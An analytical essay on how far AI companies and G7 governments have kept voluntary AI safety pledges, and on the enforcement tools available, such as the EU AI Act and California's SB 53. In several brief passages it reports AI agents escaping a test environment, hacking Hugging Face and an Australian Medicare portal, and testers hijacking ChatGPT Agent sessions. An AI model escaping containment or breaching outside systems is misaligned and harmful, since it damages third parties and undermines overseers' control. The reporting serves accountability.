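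Six signatories had published nothing: 01.ai, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on a user's own device. METR did not include either company in its list of 12.

The total has not visibly changed since. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted the same 12 companies and named the same six as missing. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers two of the six, Mistral and Zhipu.ai (now called Z.ai), and found that neither had published a framework by 3 June 2026, almost 16 months after the deadline.

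These missing frameworks are the clearest breaches of any summit pledge on AI, because checking whether a document exists requires no interpretation. Cohere published a framework even though its models are at best on the edge of the frontier, which weakens the possible defence that a company without a frontier model has nothing to write a framework about.

Mistral offered a different defence after the Future of Life Institute gave it a failing grade. It told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026) that anyone can download its models, so the businesses that use them decide which safety controls to add. That hardly justifies having no framework, though it is a reason to write a different kind from OpenAI's. Mistral may have a framework that the public cannot see. It has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which developers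 of the riskiest models give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office.

### Do the frameworks match the promise?

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the original 16 signatories against the Seoul text nine days after the deadline. It found that ten had not fulfilled every part of the pledge. The ten included Meta, which has a framework on METR's list, so publishing a framework was not enough to pass. Six companies got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. The group found the risk thresholds vague and incomplete at every company.

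Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI applied a much stricter standard. They scored each framework on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether a company states the maximum risk it will accept, for example as a number of deaths from a biological attack or a sum of economic damage from a cyberattack. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". The scores range from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%.

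A score of 18% cannot be read as the share of Seoul promises a company kept, because the signatories never promised to manage risk like a nuclear power station. The findings are more useful where the criteria overlap with the Seoul text. Signatories promised to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, yet no company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds depend on words like "severe" or "acceptable" that nobody could measure. Signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model in extreme cases, but most of the frameworks use wording such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps of this kind.

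Stelling and colleagues accept that AI companies have had far less practice than airlines, but they also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best existing provision on each criterion from its rivals. Much of the shortfall therefore consists of provisions that at least one AI company has already put in writing, so an impossible standard can't fully explain the low scores.

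For the *AI Safety Index*, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, four of which concern safety frameworks. The table shows their framework grades alongside the SaferAI scores for all 20 Seoul signatories.

| Signatory | Published a framework? | Score from Stelling and colleagues | Grade from the Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | 33% | C+ |
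| G42 | Yes | 24% | Not graded |
| Meta | Yes | 21% | C- |
| Google (DeepMind) | Yes | 20% | C |
| Amazon | Yes | 18% | Not graded |
| Microsoft | Yes | 18% | Not graded |
| Nvidia | Yes | 16% | Not graded |
| xAI | Yes | 16% | D |
| Magic | Yes | 11% | Not graded |
| Naver | Yes | 10% | Not graded |
| Cohere | Yes | 8% | Not graded |
| IBM, Samsung | Related documents only | Not scored | Not graded |
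| Zhipu.ai | No | Not scored | D- |
| Mistral AI | No | Not scored | F |
| 01.ai, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Technology Innovation Institute | No | Not scored | Not graded |

The two reviews agree on who leads, but neither is neutral. SaferAI helped G42 write the framework that came third in its own ranking. Axios points out that the Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. The grading is also oddly generous, since Zhipu.ai avoided an F on frameworks partly because it had signed safety commitments, including the one it has not kept.

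The reviewers' specific findings are more reliable than their letter grades, because anyone can check the findings against the documents. They found, for example, that xAI has no procedure linking a breached threshold to a decision about release, which makes its thresholds "effectively non-binding". If that is right, xAI's framework fails to meet the Seoul text itself, not just a stricter standard, because signatories promised to set out what they would do when a model reached a threshold.

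### What is known about conduct?

The closest thing to a systematic test of companies' conduct covers an older set of promises, which they began making to the White House in July 2023. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that made them.

The researchers divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the pledges' own wording. The promise to protect model weights, for instance, became three indicators: security practices for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which employees can reach the weights. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it did what the indicator described. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the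 rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, ahead of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed a year after the first group and so had less time to show results.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. A zero doesn't prove that a company leaves its weights unguarded, because companies have good reasons not to publish details of their security and had not promised to. But without those details, the public can't tell which companies protect their weights and which hardly do.

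The best result, 92%, was for watermarks and other ways of marking AI-generated sound and images. Several companies got full marks because they don't make models that produce sound or images, so the promise didn't apply to them. Other points were nearly as easy to earn. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which they also do to sell the models. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

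Wang and colleagues could not establish whether the pledges changed the companies' behavior, because they did not compare it with behavior before July 2023. The scores suggest that the pledges mattered less than which companies signed them. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined two months later averaged 45%. Both groups had signed more than 15 months before the scoring, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices were already closer to what it promised.

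The Future of Life Institute has more recent evidence of how companies have acted, some of it from a survey that five companies answered. Anthropic and Meta reported that they had put most of their frameworks into practice. OpenAI and Google DeepMind were still implementing theirs two years after the Seoul summit.

None of the nine companies had run human uplift trials on the flagship models that the institute examined. These trials compare people working with and without a model's help. They are one of the most direct ways to find out whether a model has crossed a threshold for biological weapons, but also among the slowest and most expensive. Skipping them does not break the Seoul pledges, because signatories design their own assessments.

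OpenAI disclosed that its model had been in broad use inside the company for a period before outsiders finished testing it. This, too, is compatible with the Seoul commitments, which firmly require an assessment only before release. Shortly before the Medicare breach, OpenAI also told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body about serious incidents. Its 83-day delay in telling the Australian government therefore looks more like a result of having no such policy than a violation of one.

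### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-documented accusation that a company broke its Seoul promises concerns Google. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it said beat rival models by "meaningful margins". It did not publish a model card with it, the document in which developers usually report safety tests. Nolan and Kahn (2025) pointed this out two weeks later in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*.

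According to TIME, Google published a short model card, with only a brief section on safety, 22 days after the release. On 28 April, after the public had been using the model for more than a month, Google added a 17-page document with results from specific tests.

On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust" in a letter to the head of Google DeepMind, organised by the campaign group PauseAI UK (*Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis*, 2025). The group's director told TIME that it was also worried about other companies' apparent violations but had focused on Google because DeepMind is based in London.

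The parliamentarians relied on three promises Google had made in the Seoul text: to test models before deploying them, with independent evaluators where appropriate; to be transparent with the public; and to disclose how governments and other outsiders were involved, if at all. Despite the last promise, Google had refused to tell journalists whether the UK's AI Security Institute had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro.

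*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports a statement from Google that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that the AI Security Institute and other outside testers had checked the model. But Google told TIME that the institute received the model only after the release.

In April, a Google executive said that the model had no model card because the release was "experimental", and that the company had already run its safety tests. Calling the release experimental is a poor excuse. Within days, Google had offered the model to all its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions, and it is hard to see how that could not count as "deployed". But the signatories never defined the word, which weakens the critics' case.

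The letter's complaint about testing is much weaker than its complaint about openness. If Google did test the model itself before 25 March, it did what the Seoul text firmly requires, since the text leaves outside testing to the company's judgment. On openness, Google took a month to publish its main test results and five months to explain the British institute's role. The Seoul text sets no deadline for either disclosure, so the fairest conclusion is probably that Google kept its promise, but very late.

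The Hiroshima code applies more directly, since it calls for a transparency report on all significant new releases. In April 2025, Google published its first report on how it applies the code. That same month, it was explaining why its newest model had no safety report. But the code sets no deadline for transparency reports either.

In July 2025 the British government, which had co-hosted the Seoul summit, was asked in Parliament about Google's compliance. The minister replied that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements" and that the AI Security Institute was in discussions with developers, but did not say whether Google had complied (Clark, 2025).

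Like Google, other AI companies have delayed safety reports. TIME reports that OpenAI took 22 days to publish one for its Deep Research tool, and that xAI had still not published one for Grok 4, which it released in July. OpenAI decided not to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". Nolan explains that OpenAI's own reasoning models outperformed GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. This supports OpenAI's decision under the wording of the Seoul commitments, which cover only frontier models.

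### How companies have revised their frameworks

The Seoul signatories may change their frameworks as long as they explain the changes publicly, and several have made changes that affect what they promised.

xAI gives the plainest example of loosening. Stelling and colleagues report that its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which scored above those thresholds in tests of hacking ability. The final framework came out in August without them. There may be an innocent explanation, such as doubts about whether the tests measured real danger. But a company that wanted to avoid ever crossing a threshold would have done the same thing.

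Anthropic's revision has drawn the most criticism, because the company had promised more than most. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's first framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* of September 2023, included a promise to pause development and deployment if adequate safeguards were not in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute describe version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, as a retreat from pausing alone to considering a pause depending on its competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has an appendix on "Commitments Related to Competitors".

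Anthropic (2026) presented the new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. This claim has some merit, since the policy now provides for regular risk reports and outside review of them. But the blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such commitments worthless at any company.

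Other developers have also loosened their commitments. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's framework now lets the company adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do, Google DeepMind has effectively dropped the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and Meta has weakened its own.

Companies can make a serious case that a pause should depend on what their competitors do. If the most careful company stops alone, a less careful one takes the lead, and the world may be no safer. But every company can reason this way, and if each measures its risk against what its rivals have already released, they can all lower their standards together without any of them feeling responsible.

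The new clauses are also hard to reconcile with the Seoul text, which has no exception for competitors. A signatory that released a model whose remaining risk it judged intolerable, because a rival had released something similar, would break its Seoul commitment even if its own framework allowed the release. The companies have weakened what they say they would do, but none is publicly known to have faced this choice or made such a release.

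Some revisions have been stricter. Google DeepMind's framework now covers manipulation, misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend) and the use of models inside the company. Meta has added detail on how its models could cause catastrophes. It has also promised to publish a description of how it intends its models to behave and to report how well they follow it. Companies are examining more risks in greater detail, but promising less about stopping.

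Changes to the policies are also becoming hard to track. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy in under three years, five of them in 2026, most recently version 3.4 in July. Its policy page offers marked-up comparisons for versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for version 3.0, which changed the policy the most. Stelling and colleagues, who studied earlier versions, warn that outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible update from a weaker promise without change logs and stated reasons.

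### How researchers score the G7's promises

Governments score much higher than companies on keeping their pledges, but their pledges were much easier to keep. The scores come from the G7 Research Group, whose volunteers have published compliance reports every year since 1996.

The group first searches the leaders' documents for commitments, which Scott defines in *G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation* as "future-oriented, politically binding" and collective. It found 148 in the texts from Kananaskis. The group then selects a few as priorities, and analysts use public information to find out what each member did about them before the next summit.

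van Nieuwstadt and Goheen (2026), in *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report*, assessed 20 of the 148. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or acting against the commitment. The group then averages the scores and converts them into percentages, so that +1 becomes 100%, 0 becomes 50% and −1 becomes 0%. A government that made a start on every promise and finished none would therefore score 50%. The members' average for Kananaskis was 80%, down from 92% for Apulia and 96% for Hiroshima.

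The day before the G7 leaders met AI executives at Evian, Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, called the G7 a "proven performer" in governing AI and quantum technology. He cited 74% compliance with its commitments on these subjects over the years, and 91% compliance with those made at Kananaskis.

The 74% covers more than AI. According to Scott, it is the average for 22 commitments on information technology, digitalisation, AI and quantum technology, out of 332 that the G7 has made. Some date from long before 2018, when AI commitments first appeared. The average is also hard to reconcile with Scott's other figures, because the lowest score was 72%, for 2019, and members scored 94% or more for 2000, 2023 and 2024.

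The 91% is the average for six commitments, although by Scott's count the leaders made 70 on digital subjects at Kananaskis. Three of the six are promises to invest in quantum technology, train workers for it, and protect data from future quantum computers. A fourth is to help poorer countries get access to digital technology. Only two concern AI. In these, the leaders promised to keep investing in programmes that help small businesses adopt AI, and to use AI in energy systems and supply chains. None of the six deals with the dangers of frontier AI, so the 91% does not measure whether governments have made it safer.

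The promise about small businesses shows why a high score can mean little. Governments only had to "sustain investments", and six of the eight members (the group also scores the EU) got full marks. Federica Marconi's *From commitments to coordination*, in *G7 France: The Évian Summit*, gives examples of what they did, including a €24 million French fund that reduces the risk of investing in AI for small firms. France would presumably want its small firms to use AI even if it had not made the pledge in Canada. The scale doesn't distinguish a government that changed its plans because of the summit from one that carried on as before.

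The lowest average mark, 31%, was for the leaders' promise to produce a specific document, a roadmap for trade in critical minerals with criteria that markets would have to meet. No member got full marks, and three got −1. One case proves little, but it fits the idea that governments find it easier to continue a policy than to deliver something new together.

Governments made their most relevant promises on frontier AI at the AI summits, so these scores do not cover them. The ministers who met in Seoul did not bring proposals on risk thresholds to Paris as planned, though they had expressed only a hope of doing so, not a firm commitment.

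The testing plans from Bletchley Park have a better record, since the UK's institute did test Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the institute depended on Google for access, and Google granted it only after releasing the model to the public.

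## What can enforce a voluntary code?

Nobody can fine a company simply for breaking the Hiroshima code or the Seoul commitments. A company can still face consequences for breaking a promise if journalists or parliaments embarrass it, if a government has tested the model or put the promise into a contract, or if a law makes some version of the promise compulsory. Legal enforcement has become much stronger since 2025. The European Commission can now fine AI developers, and California can penalise a large developer for breaking its own safety framework.

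### Reputation

Outsiders can compare a company's conduct with its published promises. If the company falls short, it may lose customers, recruits or political goodwill. This pressure worked slowly on Google, which published its test results for Gemini 2.5 Pro after journalists had asked where they were.

Politicians can put the same pressure on a regulator. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had got out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the hack from a company blog post. Yicai reports that he urged the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises frontier developers, to use its powers more actively. (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de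 sécurité* links to a report that OpenAI did notify the EU under the Act, so the complaint may have been about timing.) The office sent its first formal questions to developers within weeks, though it might well have done so anyway, since it had only just gained the power.

Reputation has little effect on a company that doesn't mind criticism. Mistral responded to its failing grade with an argument about open models rather than a safety framework. Reputational pressure also depends on outsiders finding out what happened, and they often have only a company's word about incidents inside it.

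### Outside testing

Government institutes can check a safety claim directly if the developer lets them. The main ones are the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Neither began with a legal right to examine unreleased models. They work through agreements with developers, such as those OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the US institute in August 2024. The developer largely decides which version of a model the testers get, how early they get it, and which safeguards are switched off.

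In 2025, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, and found two previously unknown security flaws. The testers could take control of a user's session about half the time by combining these flaws with a trick for hijacking the agent. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of getting the report.

That was an easy case, because the repair was quick and OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to make it. If the testers had found something that needed a three-month delay, they could only have recommended one. The US government can stop a model without relying on a summit pledge, and in June 2026 it made Anthropic suspend two on national security grounds. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) even describes approval before release as, in effect, the Trump administration's current approach. American developers may therefore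 be less free to refuse testing than the word "voluntary" suggests.

Private auditors are the other option. Six developers accepted independent audits in their September agreement with the White House, and Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's AI task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. A coalition letter to the Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), welcomed such promises but objected that they "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". An auditor chosen and paid by the company also has a reason to be lenient. Audits of company accounts have the same problem, which is why governments regulate accountants.

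### Public purchasing

A government can make a voluntary code binding on its own suppliers without passing a law. Its contracts for AI systems could, for example, require the supplier to keep an up-to-date Hiroshima report and warn affected authorities within 72 hours of a serious incident. A supplier that failed to do so would be in breach of contract, and the government could stop paying.

The US has already used this method for a different purpose. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Agencies must put the principles into their contracts. If a supplier breaks them and doesn't correct the problem in time, the agency can end the contract and charge the supplier for removing the system. A government could put the Seoul commitments into the same kind of clause.

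But a government chooses the terms of its purchases, and it may want fewer safeguards. In February 2026 the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic drop its limits on the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Purchasing terms also mostly affect the products a government buys. The agent that broke into the Australian Medicare portal was internal to OpenAI and not for sale.

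### Deception law

Companies are generally free to say nothing about safety, but in many countries they may not mislead customers about it. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive claims that matter to consumers. It has long applied this power to privacy policies. If a company promised not to share people's data and then shared it, the FTC could act against it for the false promise, even if no law had required the company to make one.

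The FTC has also applied the rule to safety claims about AI. In November 2024 it accused Evolv, which sells AI-based security scanners to schools, of falsely claiming that the scanners could detect all weapons. One scanner had missed a seven-inch knife that a student later used in a stabbing. The settlement required Evolv to stop making unsupported claims and let some school customers cancel their contracts.

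A similar case against a frontier developer would be harder to win. A regulator can test the claim "Our scanner detects all weapons", but it would struggle to prove that a company did not "devote attention" to a risk "as appropriate". Breaking a promise doesn't by itself make the promise a lie, so the regulator would usually need to show that it was misleading when the company made it. The threat of legal action may also lead a company's lawyers to make its safety framework vaguer.

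### The EU code of practice and the AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must document them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce "systemic" risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025. The Act gives little detail on how to meet these duties, so the Commission had independent experts write a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which it published in July 2025.

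Companies must meet the legal duties this code explains whether or not they sign it. One incentive to sign is legal certainty, which companies that stay out lose, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, adds that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. However, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) includes a warning that following the code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act.

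The chapter on safety and security resembles the Seoul commitments but fills many of their gaps. At Seoul, each company could choose which risks were severe, whereas signatories of the EU code must examine at least four: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They must decide in advance what level of risk they would accept and must not go ahead with a model that exceeds it. They usually have to bring in independent evaluators. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office by set deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

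About 26 companies signed at the start, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral. Meta refused because it thought the code would hold back innovation, and said Europe was on "the wrong path on AI", Euronews (2025) reported. Meta must still obey the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter and must show in other ways that it complies with the rest, according to the European Commission. No Chinese company was on the first list, TechInformed noted. According to Bertuzzi, the US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. This is an overstatement, since Meta did not sign, but companies were under real pressure.

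For the first year the Commission could not punish anyone under these rules. Since 2 August 2026 it can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to fix problems or take the model off the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, explains that the powers cover any company offering such a model in the EU, wherever it is based, and that refusing a request for information can itself lead to a fine. The Commission therefore no longer needs a developer's consent to test its model.

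The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, and has also opened separate channels for whistleblowers and complaints. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, after their agents had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had found them insufficient, and under the Hiroshima code it could not have required more.

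The Commission may lack the legal authority to act, though. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Constantin cites lawyers who argue that this exemption covers the labs' tests. It does not cover testing in "real world conditions". The Commission could argue that an agent loose on another company's servers is operating in such conditions, and the companies could reply that they never meant to run a real-world test. If the lawyers are right, the Act does not cover the kind of accident that caused the most alarm in 2026.

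Staffing is another limit. The office's evaluation unit had 36 people when its powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The enforcement made public so far consists of questions, with no fines.

### California's SB 53 and the other state laws

California, by contrast, made companies' own promises enforceable. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. He then convened a group of experts, and State Senator Scott Wiener used their recommendations to expand a new bill, SB 53 (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

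The main duties fall on developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. Such a company must publish and follow a safety framework that describes its thresholds for catastrophic risk, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators and how it handles risks from models it uses internally. It must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new frontier model. It must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or about whether it is following its framework. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

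Unlike the Seoul commitments, SB 53 sets a deadline and defines "deploy", which would have settled the dispute over Google's late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, the watchdog that had graded the Seoul signatories, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. OpenAI had rated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that this rating triggered a requirement in OpenAI's framework for safeguards against the model misbehaving without being told to, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI answered that the framework was ambiguously worded and that it required these safeguards only if the model could also work autonomously over long periods. SB 53 makes the dispute a legal question as well as one about the company's good faith, although only the attorney general can take it to court.

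The argument also shows the law's main weakness, that the company writes the rule it has to follow. A vague framework is harder to break than a precise one. A company can also loosen its framework, as several have done, if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The fines are modest too. California's maximum is $1 million for a single violation, while the EU's would be $300 million for a developer with $10 billion in revenue.

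The definition of an incident is also narrow. Broadly, a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone, or if the model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the OpenAI hack fell outside the law, which Wiener considers a mistake. The Medicare breach would probably have fallen outside it too, so even a legal deadline might not have shortened the 83 days Australia waited.

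Lobbying is part of the explanation. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, describes how the bill lost safety and liability provisions after industry pressure. Late amendments also narrowed whistleblower protections, according to Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The final text protects employees whose job is to deal with serious safety risks, but an ordinary engineer who finds a problem may not qualify.

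*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, is more favourable. It argues that governments don't yet know enough to write good detailed rules, so a law that forces companies to produce evidence is a sensible start. It also concedes that California needs better ways to evaluate models, more information about serious incidents, and a way to deal with AI systems that automate AI research. In November 2026 the state was still working out which companies the law should cover and how detailed their frameworks must be.

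New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as centered on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

### What the laws took from the summits

| Idea | Seoul commitments | Hiroshima code | EU code and AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written safety framework | Yes, public | Policies, which developers should disclose | Yes, for the AI Office | Yes, public |
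| Risk thresholds set in advance | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, the company's own |
| Report on each major new model | No | Yes, without a deadline | Yes, for the AI Office | Yes, public, by the release date |
| Telling authorities about incidents | No | "As appropriate" | Within 2 to 15 days | Usually within 15 days |
| No release if the risk is too high | Yes | Only in general terms | Yes, in the code | Only if the company's framework requires it |
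| Protection for whistleblowers | No | No | Yes | Yes, for some staff |
| Fines | No | No | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Up to $1 million per violation |

The framework with thresholds shows Seoul's influence most clearly. A few companies already used such frameworks, and the Seoul signatories made them something a legislator could treat as normal practice. The Hiroshima code includes both the transparency report and the sharing of incident information, and members of the European Parliament have acknowledged the code's influence on the AI Act.

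The resemblance does not prove that the rules came from the summits, however. Wiener credited the governor's working group, not any summit, and incident reporting is routine in aviation and medicine. The rules are enforceable because they include deadlines, definitions, fines, protection for whistleblowers and the power to demand access. The summit texts contain almost none of these, so legislators had to look elsewhere for them.

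### The bills before Congress

The US has no federal law of this kind. Members of Congress have put forward several proposals in 2026, and their content has changed quickly. A June draft by the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act followed in July and provides for independent audits, incident reporting and duties that depend on a developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

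As of 4 December, Hashim and colleagues count three serious proposals on frontier AI. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence before a company could release an advanced model. Both rely on independent organisations to do the checking. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would instead place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. That would deal with the gap that the Medicare and Hugging Face incidents exposed. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties,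 and would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models become more capable.

Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) presents the bill as bipartisan, though Maloy is the only Republican involved so far. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem.

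Companies are trying to shape the outcome. Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might even make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now.

### No international inspector

All of these powers belong to a single government or, in the EU's case, to a bloc with a common market. The International Atomic Energy Agency can send inspectors to nuclear sites under agreements with the countries concerned, and can report violations to the UN Security Council. No international body can do this for AI. The OECD checks whether the links in a company's report work, the UN's scientific panel assesses evidence, and the G7's ministers have only considered a group to coordinate their response to a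 crisis.

The EU comes closest to being able to enforce a voluntary code, because few large developers want to give up its market. But its AI Office exists to protect people in the EU, and would have no obvious reason to investigate a break-in at an Australian agency. A developer that sells nothing in Europe or the US is even harder to hold to a code. If it trained a dangerous model in a country whose government did not object, other governments could complain, restrict its supply of chips or impose sanctions, but they could not send anyone to inspect the model.

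## Are voluntary codes better than none?

Defenders of voluntary codes often ask whether a code is better than no rules at all, while critics ask whether it is better than the law a government might otherwise pass. A code can be better than no rules but worse than that law. Research on other industries has found discouraging results for codes that nobody outside the industry checks or enforces. Even a weak code can be useful, though, if it produces a kind of safety framework that a legislature later makes compulsory.

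In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies asked governments for binding rules, while the White House preferred voluntary ones.

### Who signs, and what they will accept

A voluntary code covers only the companies that sign it, and the most reckless developers have the least reason to sign. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which compares several ways of governing AI, rates the labs' voluntary commitments as the weakest design in its sample, partly because companies choose whether to take part. Gaps in participation support this. Meta and xAI have never reported under the Hiroshima code, and DeepSeek and Alibaba have not signed the Seoul commitments.

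Defenders can reply that few companies can train a frontier model, so a code can do a lot of good without being universal. A refusal to sign is also informative, because customers and regulators can ask the company why. And laws do not reach every developer either. But this reply gets weaker as the technology spreads. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards.

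Critics also expect a code's wording to be only as strong as the most reluctant party will accept. The Hiroshima code, which needed the agreement of every G7 government, frequently uses the phrase "as appropriate". *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) likewise criticises companies' ethical principles for AI as often too abstract to give detailed guidance.

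The defenders' best counterexample is the Seoul text, in which companies promised not to release a model at all in extreme cases. A shared minimum also leaves a careful company free to promise more. But the most detailed code AI companies have signed is the EU's, and the law behind it applies to them whether or not they sign. Companies seem more willing to accept precise wording when the law already binds them, which supports the critics more than the defenders.

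### What competition does to a promise

Competition gives even a well-meaning signatory a reason to break its commitments. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, one of the competing companies, warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a commercial "race to the bottom" can make AI's risks more acute.

An example with two developers shows the problem. Each has a new model and must either delay its release for more testing or rush it. The numbers are invented and represent how good each outcome is for that developer.

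| | B delays | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A delays** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A rushes** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B delays, A gets 3 by delaying and 4 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 0 by delaying and 1 by rushing. So A does better by rushing whatever B does, and the same reasoning applies to B. Both rush and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both delayed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

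If both companies sign a pledge to delay, each still gains by breaking it, because the pledge alone changes none of the numbers.

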